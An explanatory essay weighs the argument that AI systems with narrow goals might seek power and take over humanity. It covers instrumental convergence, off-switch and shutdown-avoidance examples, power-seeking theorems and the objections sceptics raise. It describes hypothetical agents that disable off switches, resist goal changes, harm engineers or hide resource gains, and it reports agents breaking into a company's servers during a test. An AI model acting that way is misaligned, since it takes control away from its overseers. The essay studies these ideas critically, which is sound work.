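# Could an AI system with narrow goals take over the world? The argument and the sceptical case

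## What does the takeover claim say, and what counts as a narrow goal?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system, or a group of them, gains lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* reports that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and that Norbert Wiener warned less than a decade later that intelligent machines would pursue objectives of their own and people would be unable to stop them. The modern argument adds that the machine's objective could be trivial. Money, computing power, influence and freedom from interference help with almost any aim, so an AI system with a trivial aim might still have reason to gather them.

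Suppose a factory owner tells a very capable AI system to make one million paperclips. The system can write software, place orders, hire people and move money between accounts. Believers and sceptics both expect it to start by buying wire, but they disagree about what it would do next.

A believer reasons that the system will fall short of a million clips if its owner switches it off after 400,000, its supplier goes bankrupt or its money runs out. Spare cash, spare machines and an off switch that nobody can reach all make success more likely. If the system is far better than people at acquiring such things, the believer sees no obvious point at which it would stop before nobody could interfere with it.

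A sceptic expects a system asked for a million paperclips to simply fill the order. The order is small, the ordinary way of filling it is cheap, and seizing a country would be a slower and more dangerous way to do it. The sceptic adds that any system useful enough to sell will have learned far more about its owner's wishes than how many paperclips to make. And a system that did try to seize control would face opposition from banks, police forces and engineers with access to the power supply.

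This example is a milder version of the paperclip maximiser, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and the stock example in this literature. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work of 2003. The order is capped at one million to make the takeover claim harder to defend, because if the argument works only for goals without a ceiling, adding a ceiling is an easy remedy.

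### Four meanings of "narrow"

Most people would call the million-paperclip goal narrow. "Narrow" can mean at least four properties, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

Strictly, a narrow goal is one about a single small matter, such as paperclips, a game or a test. Such a goal can still be open-ended. "Make as many paperclips as possible" concerns only paperclips, but no number of them would complete it. A narrow goal can also be pursued by a wide range of means. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. They point out that it could use money to hire research assistants or to pay for computers that search through possible proofs.

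A bounded goal is one that an agent can complete, such as making a million paperclips. A bounded goal can still be large. Eradicating malaria is bounded because there would be a last case, but it would involve the health systems of half the world's countries.

Another kind of narrow goal is the short-horizon goal, which concerns only results in the near future. "Earn as much money as you can before midnight" has a deadline less than a day away but no limit on the amount. The paperclip order does limit the amount but, as the owner phrased it, has no deadline.

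The last property, being domain-limited, describes the system, whatever its goal. A system is domain-limited if all its possible actions lie within a single field. A program that can output only legal chess moves may try to win every game for as long as its hardware lasts, but this raises no concern about takeover because chess moves can't acquire resources outside the game, such as servers. A system that can also run commands on the computer hosting the match is not domain-limited, even if its goal is only to win one game. That goal concerns a small matter, can be completed and will soon be over, but the system could pursue it by reading the opponent's files or editing the record of the board.

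A system with very wide abilities can have a narrow goal, and the AI agents now in commercial use come close to this. Tarsney describes how they work. A person states an objective in ordinary language, a language model draws up a plan, and software around the model carries out the plan and feeds back the results. The objective may be as small as fixing one error in a program, but the model has learned from text on nearly every subject people write about. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, implies that a system with such broad knowledge could keep a small goal. Saying that a system "was only trying to pass a test" describes the subject of its goal, and perhaps its duration, but not the range of actions open to it.

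### Agents, goals and optimisers

Tarsney roughly defines an artificial agent as an AI system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and that behaves in whatever ways it believes will best achieve those goals. Words like "want" and "believe" are shorthand here. Bales and colleagues note that the argument assumes only that AI systems will be very good at the tasks by which one gains power, not that they will be conscious, be persons, or have anything like human desires.

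A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants only as a means. The paperclip system's final goal is a million clips. The wire, rented machines and bank balance are instrumental, so the system would have no use for them if it no longer wanted the clips. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival, resources and power.

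Much of the theory concerns an idealised agent called an expected-utility maximiser, which scores every outcome with a number and always picks the action with the highest average score. Suppose the paperclip agent scores a million clips as 1, none as 0 and 600,000 as 0.6. One supplier is certain to deliver wire for 600,000. Another has an 80 per cent chance of delivering enough for the full million and otherwise delivers nothing. The agent takes the second supplier, whose average score is 0.8 rather than 0.6, though a cautious manager might well take the first. The scores could be about paperclips, human welfare or anything else, because the definition only constrains how the agent chooses. Tarsney's own analysis assumes this kind of agent, but he calls the assumption substantive and doubts a common argument that heavily optimised systems must end up fitting it.

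A general optimiser is a system that can search across every kind of action for the one that best achieves its goal. A chess program that picks the move with the best estimated chance of winning is close to an expected-utility maximiser within chess, but it is far from a general optimiser because it searches only chess moves. The takeover argument is about systems that come close to being both, or at least systems that plan well over a very wide range of actions.

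### The argument in four premises

The claim that a system like the paperclip-maker might take over rests on four premises.

- Agency premise: advanced AI systems will pursue goals in the wider world. A sceptic denies that useful systems have to be goal-pursuers of this sort, when they could be tools that answer, draft or calculate on request.
- Convergence premise: for most such goals, power is a useful means. A sceptic denies that power as such helps with the goals real systems will have, or that anyone can say which option brings "more power" before knowing the goal.
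- Extent premise: the systems would seek so much power that humanity would lose control. A sceptic denies that a use for some power is a reason to take all of it.
- Success premise: the attempt would succeed despite human and other resistance. A sceptic denies that intelligence turns into control of the world quickly or reliably enough for that.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, works from a different version of the argument, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six steps about what will happen by 2070: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build powerful agentic systems; (2) there will be strong incentives to do so; (3) systems with the right goals will be much harder to make than misaligned ones (systems with goals their makers did not intend) that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in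 high-impact ways; (5) the problem will grow until humanity has lost all power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. The last step is a value judgement, and some philosophers reject it, for instance because they think adding happy people who would otherwise not exist does not make the world better. The four premises leave it out, since they stop at the loss of control. They also have no separate premise about the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals. That difficulty enters mainly through the extent premise, because a paperclip agent that also cared enough about leaving people in charge would stop short of taking over.

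Thorstad argues for keeping convergence and extent apart, though many statements of the argument combine them. He starts from Bostrom's much-quoted definition, which moves in a single sentence from the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals to the claim that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad objects that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help, and that pursuing some of it is very different from pursuing so much that humanity permanently loses control. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people seek some money, but few rob banks and almost nobody tries to rule the world.

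It's a good example, but less reassuring than it first seems. Thorstad is kept from robbing the bank by other things he values. A believer in the takeover claim can accept this and still ask whether the paperclip system has any counterpart to those values, strong enough to restrain it when it could gain a great deal of power. Thorstad would reply that believers haven't shown that it lacks one, and that the burden of proof is theirs.

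Critics dispute different premises of the argument. Bales and colleagues cite Eric Drexler for the view that it is both possible and desirable to build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense. This denies the agency premise. They contrast his view with Carlsmith's argument that goal-pursuing systems are so useful for complicated work that developers will build them on purpose, or produce them by accident in training. J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some means are convergent but, on Tarsney's reading, does not count power-seeking among them. Tarsney himself thinks the convergence premise contains at least an element of truth but is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves. His position is consistent, because the argument needs all four of its premises to be true.

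### The dispute in late 2026

In 2023 more than 350 AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In the autumn of 2026, warnings from the industry began to include short timelines. The Korea Times reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

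Paul Christiano has given the most explicit numbers. He helped invent the method of training language models on human ratings that made ChatGPT possible, and he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three, and said these were subjective beliefs not based on a precise model. His reason relates directly to the paperclip case. Developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, and an agent pursuing something correlated with reward could have a motive to seek resources and hide what it has done. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that by mid-November he was saying the risk of a takeover in the next year looked more like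 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He was speaking as a private citizen, and the two statements describe the event in slightly different words, so the rise from 4 to 10 is only approximate. His estimate also depends heavily on what people do. Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, reports that Christiano puts the risk at roughly 50 per cent if the world builds AI as fast and as easily as it can.

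On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without limit. He insisted that this path is not inevitable. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, traces the post to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. Other mathematicians had not yet checked the proof. Wang discusses how capable the systems will be but does not explain why they would seek control, so his post bears mostly on the success premise.

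The best-known opponent is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and used to be Meta's chief AI scientist. At a meeting in Seoul in October he called an AI takeover of the world science fiction. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he argued that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity, and that AI improves gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. Christiano could accept the first point, since his forecast is about systems that do not exist yet, but the second is a disagreement about the success premise. When Elon Musk declared in November that superintelligence had already arrived, LeCun answered that there are still no cars that can drive themselves in all conditions, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

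Other critics emphasise different dangers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, thinks AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation but sees no credible near-term route to extinction, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, denies that superintelligence is coming and says the danger comes from the people who own the technology. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. That may be a fair complaint about priorities, but it does not challenge any of the four premises.

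Experts still disagree about the risk. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, found early signs of some of the relevant abilities, though not at a level that would allow a loss of control, and called the risk "unusually ambiguous". In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), two forecasters estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put it at about 20 per cent and Daniel Kokotajlo at over 50 per cent, but they agreed that a serious plan is needed at either probability.

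Both sides also cite an event from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" inside badly designed test environments. In Wiblin's summary, Christiano holds that the episode unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, and that the main things missing were a view of humans as obstacles and the ambition to take over completely. These descriptions are compatible. Agents that stick to an assigned task and break into a company along the way are roughly what we should expect if the convergence premise is true, and the extent premise has to supply the ambition that Christiano found missing.

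## Why would an agent with a modest goal want power?

The standard argument for the convergence premise began with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's example of a chess-playing robot. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. It predicted that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a short lecture, predicts that without very careful design even a chess robot will behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", resisting shutdown, breaking into other machines to copy itself, and stealing resources.

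Omohundro assumes only that a robot has a goal and takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) makes the argument for survival simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play once it is off, so it should try to stay on. The argument for acquiring resources is just as short. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and the robot has no built-in concern for whoever loses them.

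The robot also has reason to protect its goal, because its future moves will depend on its future goals. If an engineer rewrites it to prefer checkers, it will play checkers from then on, which its current goal would rate almost as badly as being switched off. Improving its own software helps in every later game, as long as the change doesn't accidentally alter the goal. Omohundro allows some exceptions to goal protection. For example, an agent might deliberately add a desire for revenge to its goals and show this to its rivals, because a credible threat deters attack.

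Omohundro also argues that such systems will come to resemble expected-utility maximisers. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel, and a system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove such faults. But the reason may be weak, because an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort.

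*Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), from Omohundro's website, extends the argument about survival to murder. If the robot believes that its engineer will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the engineer. This conclusion does follow, but only because the robot cares about nothing except chess, and a simple chess goal gives it no reason to avoid murder.

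### The coffee and the off switch

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a shorter version of the argument in his lecture slides. A robot told to fetch the coffee reasons that it can't do so if it is dead, so it should disable its off switch. In an exchange with LeCun and others, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell turned this into a toy decision problem. The agent is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell says the best policy is to press the button, and he calls this a simple mathematical observation.

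The observation depends on the agent losing less by pressing the button than by risking a switch-off. In an invented example, the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is one in a thousand. The agent scores 0.999 on average if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses, so it presses. If disabling a person subtracts 0.01 from the score, pressing yields 0.99 and the agent leaves the human alone. A practical drawback could have the same effect. If reaching for the button made the robot spill the coffee once in every 500 trips, pressing would yield 0.998 on average, and the agent would again leave the human alone.

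Russell's result therefore holds for an agent that has no other values and can press the button without penalty. But the example also gives the argument some support, because a small penalty no longer deters the agent once a switch-off is likely enough. If the chance of a switch-off rises to 5 per cent, leaving the button alone yields only 0.95, so the agent presses it despite the penalty.

Russell thinks designers could avoid this behaviour by building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. If a person reaches for the off switch, that gives such a machine evidence about what people want, so its best plan can include letting them press it. This fits Omohundro's definition of a drive as something designers can counteract, though they have to know how and remember to do it.

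### Bostrom's five convergent means

The best-known version of the argument is in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which lists five means that would help with a wide range of final goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The factory's paperclip system has some use for each. It needs to be running to finish the order, and faster planning, better machines and spare wire all reduce the chance of falling short. It also has a reason to keep its present goal. If the owner decides after 400,000 clips that he would rather have staples, a system that accepts the change will fall 600,000 clips short of its original goal.

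Bostrom thinks keeping the goal is in a sense more basic than survival. Software can copy itself, so the paperclip system could let its owner delete the copy in the factory as long as another copy with the same goal kept running elsewhere. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a case in which two AI systems share a goal and the weaker one might destroy itself to leave the stronger in charge.

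Bostrom himself gives many of the other exceptions. An agent may make keeping its promises a new final goal, and let others verify this, because nobody will trade with it otherwise. Better thinking isn't worth the resources it takes if an agent can get reliable advice. The sea squirt larva, his example from nature, swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for life and digests part of its own brain. New technology may take more resources to obtain and learn than it saves, and an agent that can't expand easily, or that has equally powerful competitors, may have no reason to gather more resources.

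His case for unlimited acquisition concerns a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals. Such an agent could build one self-copying space probe and let the copies collect resources for it, so further expansion would take almost no effort. Even if it cared only about what happened on its home planet, it could use material from elsewhere to compute better plans and build stronger defences. The argument is important for narrow goals because it gives an agent whose goal covers one small region a reason to gather resources far beyond it. But it depends heavily on expansion being this easy, whereas the paperclip system would have to fight people for every extra server.

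Crawford (2023) discusses an OpenAI experiment that shows, on a small scale, how much an agent's situation affects whether it seeks control of resources. Two agents hid and two others looked for them in a simulated world of walls, boxes and ramps, and training rewarded only successful hiding or seeking. The hiders left the ramps alone until the seekers learned to climb walls with them. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps away, and eventually to lock every movable object. Crawford reads this as poor evidence that an AI system with a harmless goal would try to acquire everything, though he concedes that a cleverer agent might have foreseen the danger and locked the ramps from the start.

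### Useful, sought, and sought at any cost

Thorstad distinguishes three claims. The first, Goal Realization, is that things such as power would help with a wide range of goals, which is essentially the convergence premise. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that many intelligent agents would be likely to seek those things. The third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that they would seek enough of them to disempower humanity permanently. This is the extent premise, and the chess robot example doesn't establish it for agents in general.

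Thorstad's example of a bank robbery he would not commit shows why each step needs its own argument. Goal Realization is true of him because money is useful to him. Goal Pursuit is also true of him because he very much hopes his employer will keep paying him every month. But nobody could infer from his interest in a salary that he would rob a bank. He adds that most people would find world domination rather unappealing even if they thought they could achieve it.

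Omohundro's robot lacks the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank, so the argument depends heavily on whether future AI systems will resemble the robot or Thorstad. People who accept the argument usually answer that developers will produce misaligned systems. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to either give far too little weight to human disempowerment or be able to gain so much of something else that the gain outweighs it. The coffee robot with its penalty of 0.01 is a small-scale example of the second kind.

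Training does produce wrong goals. Researchers trained one simple agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to value the keys themselves, so where there were plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Russell imagines a far worse case: people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours to test drugs. Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused on moral grounds. He concludes that systems with this much moral understanding are much less likely to take a badly worded goal literally, and adds that no known training error comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument depends on.

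The refusal is good evidence that the model knows what people would object to, but weaker evidence of how a model behaves deep into a long task when nobody has raised the moral question. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers could presumably have explained why that was wrong. Still, the break-in fell far short of disempowering humanity, and Thorstad is right that people who believe AI agents would go that far need an argument for it.

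### Trade instead of theft

Even an agent that wants power and has no scruples might do best by earning it. Most people who want a house earn the money to buy one. Their goals often conflict, which is partly why we need criminal law, but contracts and courts let them get much of what they want without fighting, and theft usually leaves the thief worse off. The paperclip system could likewise sell its services, keep a reserve and sign up a second supplier.

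Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, proposes that the key question is how much an AI system expects to gain from cooperation compared with conflict. A system that could plausibly defeat humanity, but is far from certain to, has less reason to try. Suppose honest work gives the paperclip system a 98 per cent chance of completing its order, while seizing power would guarantee the order if it succeeded and end in shutdown if it failed. The system should then try to seize power only if it is more than 98 per cent sure of succeeding. A system that wanted as many clips as possible might accept much worse odds, because control of the world would bring it far more clips than any customer would order.

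Self-Aware Systems (2009), which has appeared on Omohundro's own website, makes a related argument for peace. It describes powerful agents that make themselves ever more complicated so that rivals must waste resources on understanding them. This waste gives all sides a reason to coexist. Most computer scientists believe that setting puzzles is easier than solving them, and if they are right, some weaker agents could withstand stronger ones.

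Bostrom replies that such good behaviour lasts only as long as circumstances reward it. An agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi may cooperate with people for years because cooperation yields the most digits. If it later expects to get more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour will "instantly take a sinister turn". We could have learned very little about this from the earlier years of honest trade.

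The sceptic can answer that AI systems may never become too capable for the law to restrain, because courts, banks and police forces would use AI too, and law enforcement could improve along with the agents it restrains. The disagreement is then about the success premise. The objection from lawful means does show that we can't predict violence from a desire for resources alone, but lawful conduct can also do harm. A system that bought most of the world's computing power at market prices might leave people with no practical way to take back control.

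### More power than what?

Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* challenges the claim that agents with different goals share reasons to seek great power. Almost every philosopher accepts that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of its goals. The obvious account is that an action promotes a goal by making success more likely, but that leaves open what to compare the action with.

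Judging whether an action promotes a goal by comparing it with doing nothing gives the wrong result in a case Sharadin invents. Artie has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it unless he does something more, such as asking about his application. Doing nothing obviously promotes his goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin proposes that an action promotes a goal only relative to a particular alternative.

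The claim that extreme resources promote almost any goal is incomplete without a stated alternative. Extreme resources help with almost any goal when the alternative is having none, but an agent will rarely have only those two options. Sharadin remarks that we could ensure this by giving every agent, artificial or human, a basic income. It would be alarming if an agent had reason to seek extreme rather than moderate resources, but many goals provide no such reason. For example, if Sharadin wants a stick of gum from the corner store right now, a million dollars helps him no more than one dollar does.

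He reaches the same conclusion from a rival theory, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. If a millionaire's goal is to buy gum, gaining one more dollar doesn't bring the world any closer to matching it. For open-ended goals such as calculating pi, he distinguishes having vast resources from pursuing them. Pursuing vast resources is harder than pursuing a moderate amount, and it can fail in more devastating ways.

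Sharadin's argument works better for money than for the off switch. When the owner is about to stop the machine at 400,000 clips, the system faces only two outcomes, running or not running, and a basic income would not help. But it has a reason to stay on only until the order is complete, and the easiest way to do that may be to ask the owner for another week.

The gum example is also weaker than it looks. A million dollars would probably raise the chance of success slightly, because it might persuade a shopkeeper to reopen after locking up. An expected-utility maximiser counts even that small increase, and whether it pursues the million depends on how hard the money is to get. Bostrom expects acquiring resources to become much easier as technology improves. Sharadin's distinction between having and pursuing matters much less for an agent that can acquire things with almost no effort than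 for one that can't.

The informal argument establishes that power is often useful. An agent that plans ahead will usually benefit from staying in operation, keeping its goal and having enough money and computing power, and Sharadin accepts that for almost any goal plenty is better than nothing. How much more the agent would seek depends on what it would have to give up to get more and how heavily it weighs the people in its way. The argument doesn't establish either, and Omohundro only stipulates that his imaginary chess robot gives those people no weight.

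## Can it be proved that most goals favour power?

Omohundro's chess robot is an imagined agent with one goal, and a sceptic can reply that agents with other goals would behave differently. Some researchers have instead tried to work out how many of all the goals an agent could have are best pursued by gaining power.

The best-known theorem of this kind is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). They proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it best for an agent to avoid shutdown and keep its options open. LeCun and others had argued that people fear power-seeking machines because they project human instincts onto them, but the agent in this model has no instincts and only collects as much reward as it can.

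### Ten places to end up

The theorem is about Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it). The environment has a finite number of states, such as positions in a maze. At each step the agent takes an action that moves it to another state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function, which represents the goal, gives every state a number that the agent collects whenever it is in that state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

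Later rewards may count for less. The agent multiplies a reward that is t steps away by γ to the power t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.5, a reward three steps away counts an eighth as much as an immediate one. When γ is close to 0, rewards beyond the next state have almost no effect on the agent's choices. As γ approaches 1, the agent's goal becomes maximising its average reward over an endless future.

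Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off or walk into a corridor that leads to nine rooms. Shutdown is permanent, and the agent can never leave a room once it enters, so there are ten possible end states. Suppose also that ten different rewards are assigned at random, one to each end state. A fully patient agent ignores the moment it spends in the corridor and chooses the end state with the highest reward. That end state is shutdown in one-tenth of the possible assignments, and in the rest the agent does better to stay on.

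The theorem uses this kind of count to define "most reward functions". Turner and colleagues take any reward function, list every way of reassigning its rewards to the states, and count the versions under which each of two options is better. An option "tends to be optimal" if it is better under at least as many versions as its rival, whichever reward function the list started from. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a majority of nine in ten, which is specific to this layout.

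The proof relies on the fact that if a deal favours shutdown, swapping the card on shutdown with the card on any one of the rooms produces a deal that favours the corridor. Because there are nine rooms to swap with, many more deals favour the corridor than favour shutdown. The general theorem requires an environment where the same swap works, meaning that the outcomes on one side include a relabelled copy of the outcomes on the other.

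The agent's patience matters too. With γ at 0.9, the reward for standing in the corridor makes up a tenth of the value of going that way, and the best room the rest. With γ close to 0, only the corridor counts, and a random card on the corridor beats a random card on shutdown only half the time. Turner and colleagues observe the same thing in their own example. They have a version of the theorem that covers every discount rate, but few environments meet its conditions. Their broader result about shutdown is for agents that maximise average reward for ever.

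They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it like this:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average, over reward functions, of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward of s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average of a single draw, and the corridor has a power of 0.9, the average of the best of nine draws. A tenth room would raise the corridor's power only to about 0.91. In this model, an agent with many options gains very little from one more, which makes it harder to argue that an agent that prefers having options will seek them without limit.

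Seeking power in this sense is not automatically optimal, as Turner and colleagues show with a counterexample. An agent can settle in one of three places. One road leads to all three, and a short cut leads to two of them. The first road gives the agent more power (0.75 against about 0.67), but it is the better choice for only a third of randomly drawn rewards. For the other two thirds, the agent can reach the best place sooner by the short cut.

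Many environments have the structure the shutdown result requires. In Pac-Man, if a ghost catches the player, the game ends on a single screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of different end points. Most ways of assigning rewards to those end points make it best to stay alive, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

The theorems of Turner and colleagues cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can see completely, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. Their measure of power also assumes that the agent acts optimally. Some policy picks the winning lottery numbers, but we would not say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of other agents, but they say they have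 not proved that a superintelligent system would seek power.

### From staying on to taking over

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but objects to how people use it. His first objection is that the theorem concerns shutdown, while the argument for takeover needs a claim about conquest. If an AI system already had the goal of disempowering humanity, a tendency to resist shutdown would help explain why we couldn't turn it off. But this tendency gives us no reason to think the system has that goal.

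Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap. A believer might say that an agent keeps the most options open by taking every resource it can and making sure people can't take them back. Thorstad replies that disempowering people could also close off options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. And an agent that likes having options won't necessarily cause a catastrophe to keep them, any more than a person would. Or a believer might say that the theorem is about power. But power here means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales or drink green tea will seek it too.

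The objection is sound. The corridor and its nine rooms contain no people, so nobody loses anything when the agent enters a room, and we can't use the model to work out whether the agent would push somebody aside to get there. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand when power-seeking policies disempower others. At best, their theorem supports the convergence premise for one convergent means, staying in operation. It gives no support to the extent premise.

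In another of his objections, Thorstad supposes that designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland has 91 states, adding it to the example with nine rooms gives 100 places to end up, and the highest card lands in Dreamland in 91 deals out of 100. By the same reasoning that showed most goals to favour staying on, most goals now favour entering Dreamland and staying there.

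Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with an unpleasant choice. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then we could easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland and telling the agents about it. Or they can say that a clever agent would notice that 91 ways of counting sheep are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but it gives up the method of counting states, which was the only reason to think that agents would avoid shutdown.

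A believer should probably give the second answer and accept its drawback. The paperclip system gets no clips in any of the 91 sheep-counting states, so their number makes no difference to it. It avoids shutdown for the same reason, because a machine that is off makes no clips. This is a good reason, but it is Omohundro's informal one, and it depends on the agent's goal. Dreamland shows that the count depends on how finely we divide the world into states, and no division is naturally the right one.

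### Would training deal the cards at random?

Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can't infer how any actual agent behaves from facts about reassigned rewards. An agent acts only on the rewards it has. One that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will switch itself off, even though most ways of reassigning those values among the states would make it stay on. The reassignments matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with those values.

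Thorstad illustrates this with a man who could help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. If he could also blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500), and the four values were assigned to the options at random, he would prefer a crime three times out of four, up from one in two. Yet the extra options make him no more dangerous, because his upbringing gave him his actual values and was never likely to give him the shuffled ones. Thorstad argues that the number of bad options would likewise not make a superintelligent system dangerous if it had a decent, though imperfect, ability to learn morality.

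This is the most damaging of the three objections, because it applies to any argument based on counting goals without regard to where they come from. Turner and colleagues partly concede it when they write that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But the objection leaves open whether training produces safe goals, and we have to look at training to find out.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, summarises two later theorems that move some way in this direction. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli extended the result beyond optimal agents to a broad class of decision-makers that can be directed towards different goals by changing their settings. In 2023 Krakovna and Kramár argued that an agent which learns a goal consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark says this second result replaces one idealisation with another, because it is an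 analysis rather than an experiment and assumes that the trained agent acquires such a goal.

It is a better idealisation, though. If nobody had ever tried to switch off the paperclip system during training, "make clips" and "make clips, but stop when asked" would have earned the same reward, so the training would give us no evidence about which goal the system had learned. If the owner had often switched it off during training and rewarded it for stopping, only the second goal would fit. The number of shutdown-avoiding goals that fit the training therefore depends heavily on what the training included, and no theorem about goals in general can determine that number.

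### What would a random desire favour?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the convergence premise without using the formalism of reinforcement learning. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. For the sake of argument, he accepts two assumptions he finds questionable, that Sia would have desires at all and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He models Sia's desires as scores, one for each complete way the world might turn out. Every outcome has the same expected score, scores above that average are as likely as scores below it, and knowing one outcome's score doesn't help us predict the others.

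In a single decision between two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. Conquering a country is no more likely to appeal to her than doing a crossword. This is consistent with the figure of nine in ten. She prefers shutdown to any particular room half the time, but she usually doesn't choose it because she would have to prefer it to all nine.

Gallow finds the same effect when Sia can make further choices later. In one of his cases, she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait and see what she can have tomorrow. She has an even chance of preferring today's prize to any single later one, but a poor chance of preferring it to all of them, so she will probably wait. Random desires therefore favour choices that lead to more choices.

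But an agent that favours options leading to further choices may not favour survival. Gallow offers Sia a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. Only the roulette leads to further choices, so random desires make her more likely to choose it. He also points out that a world without people might offer her fewer choices, because other agents constantly force us to make decisions.

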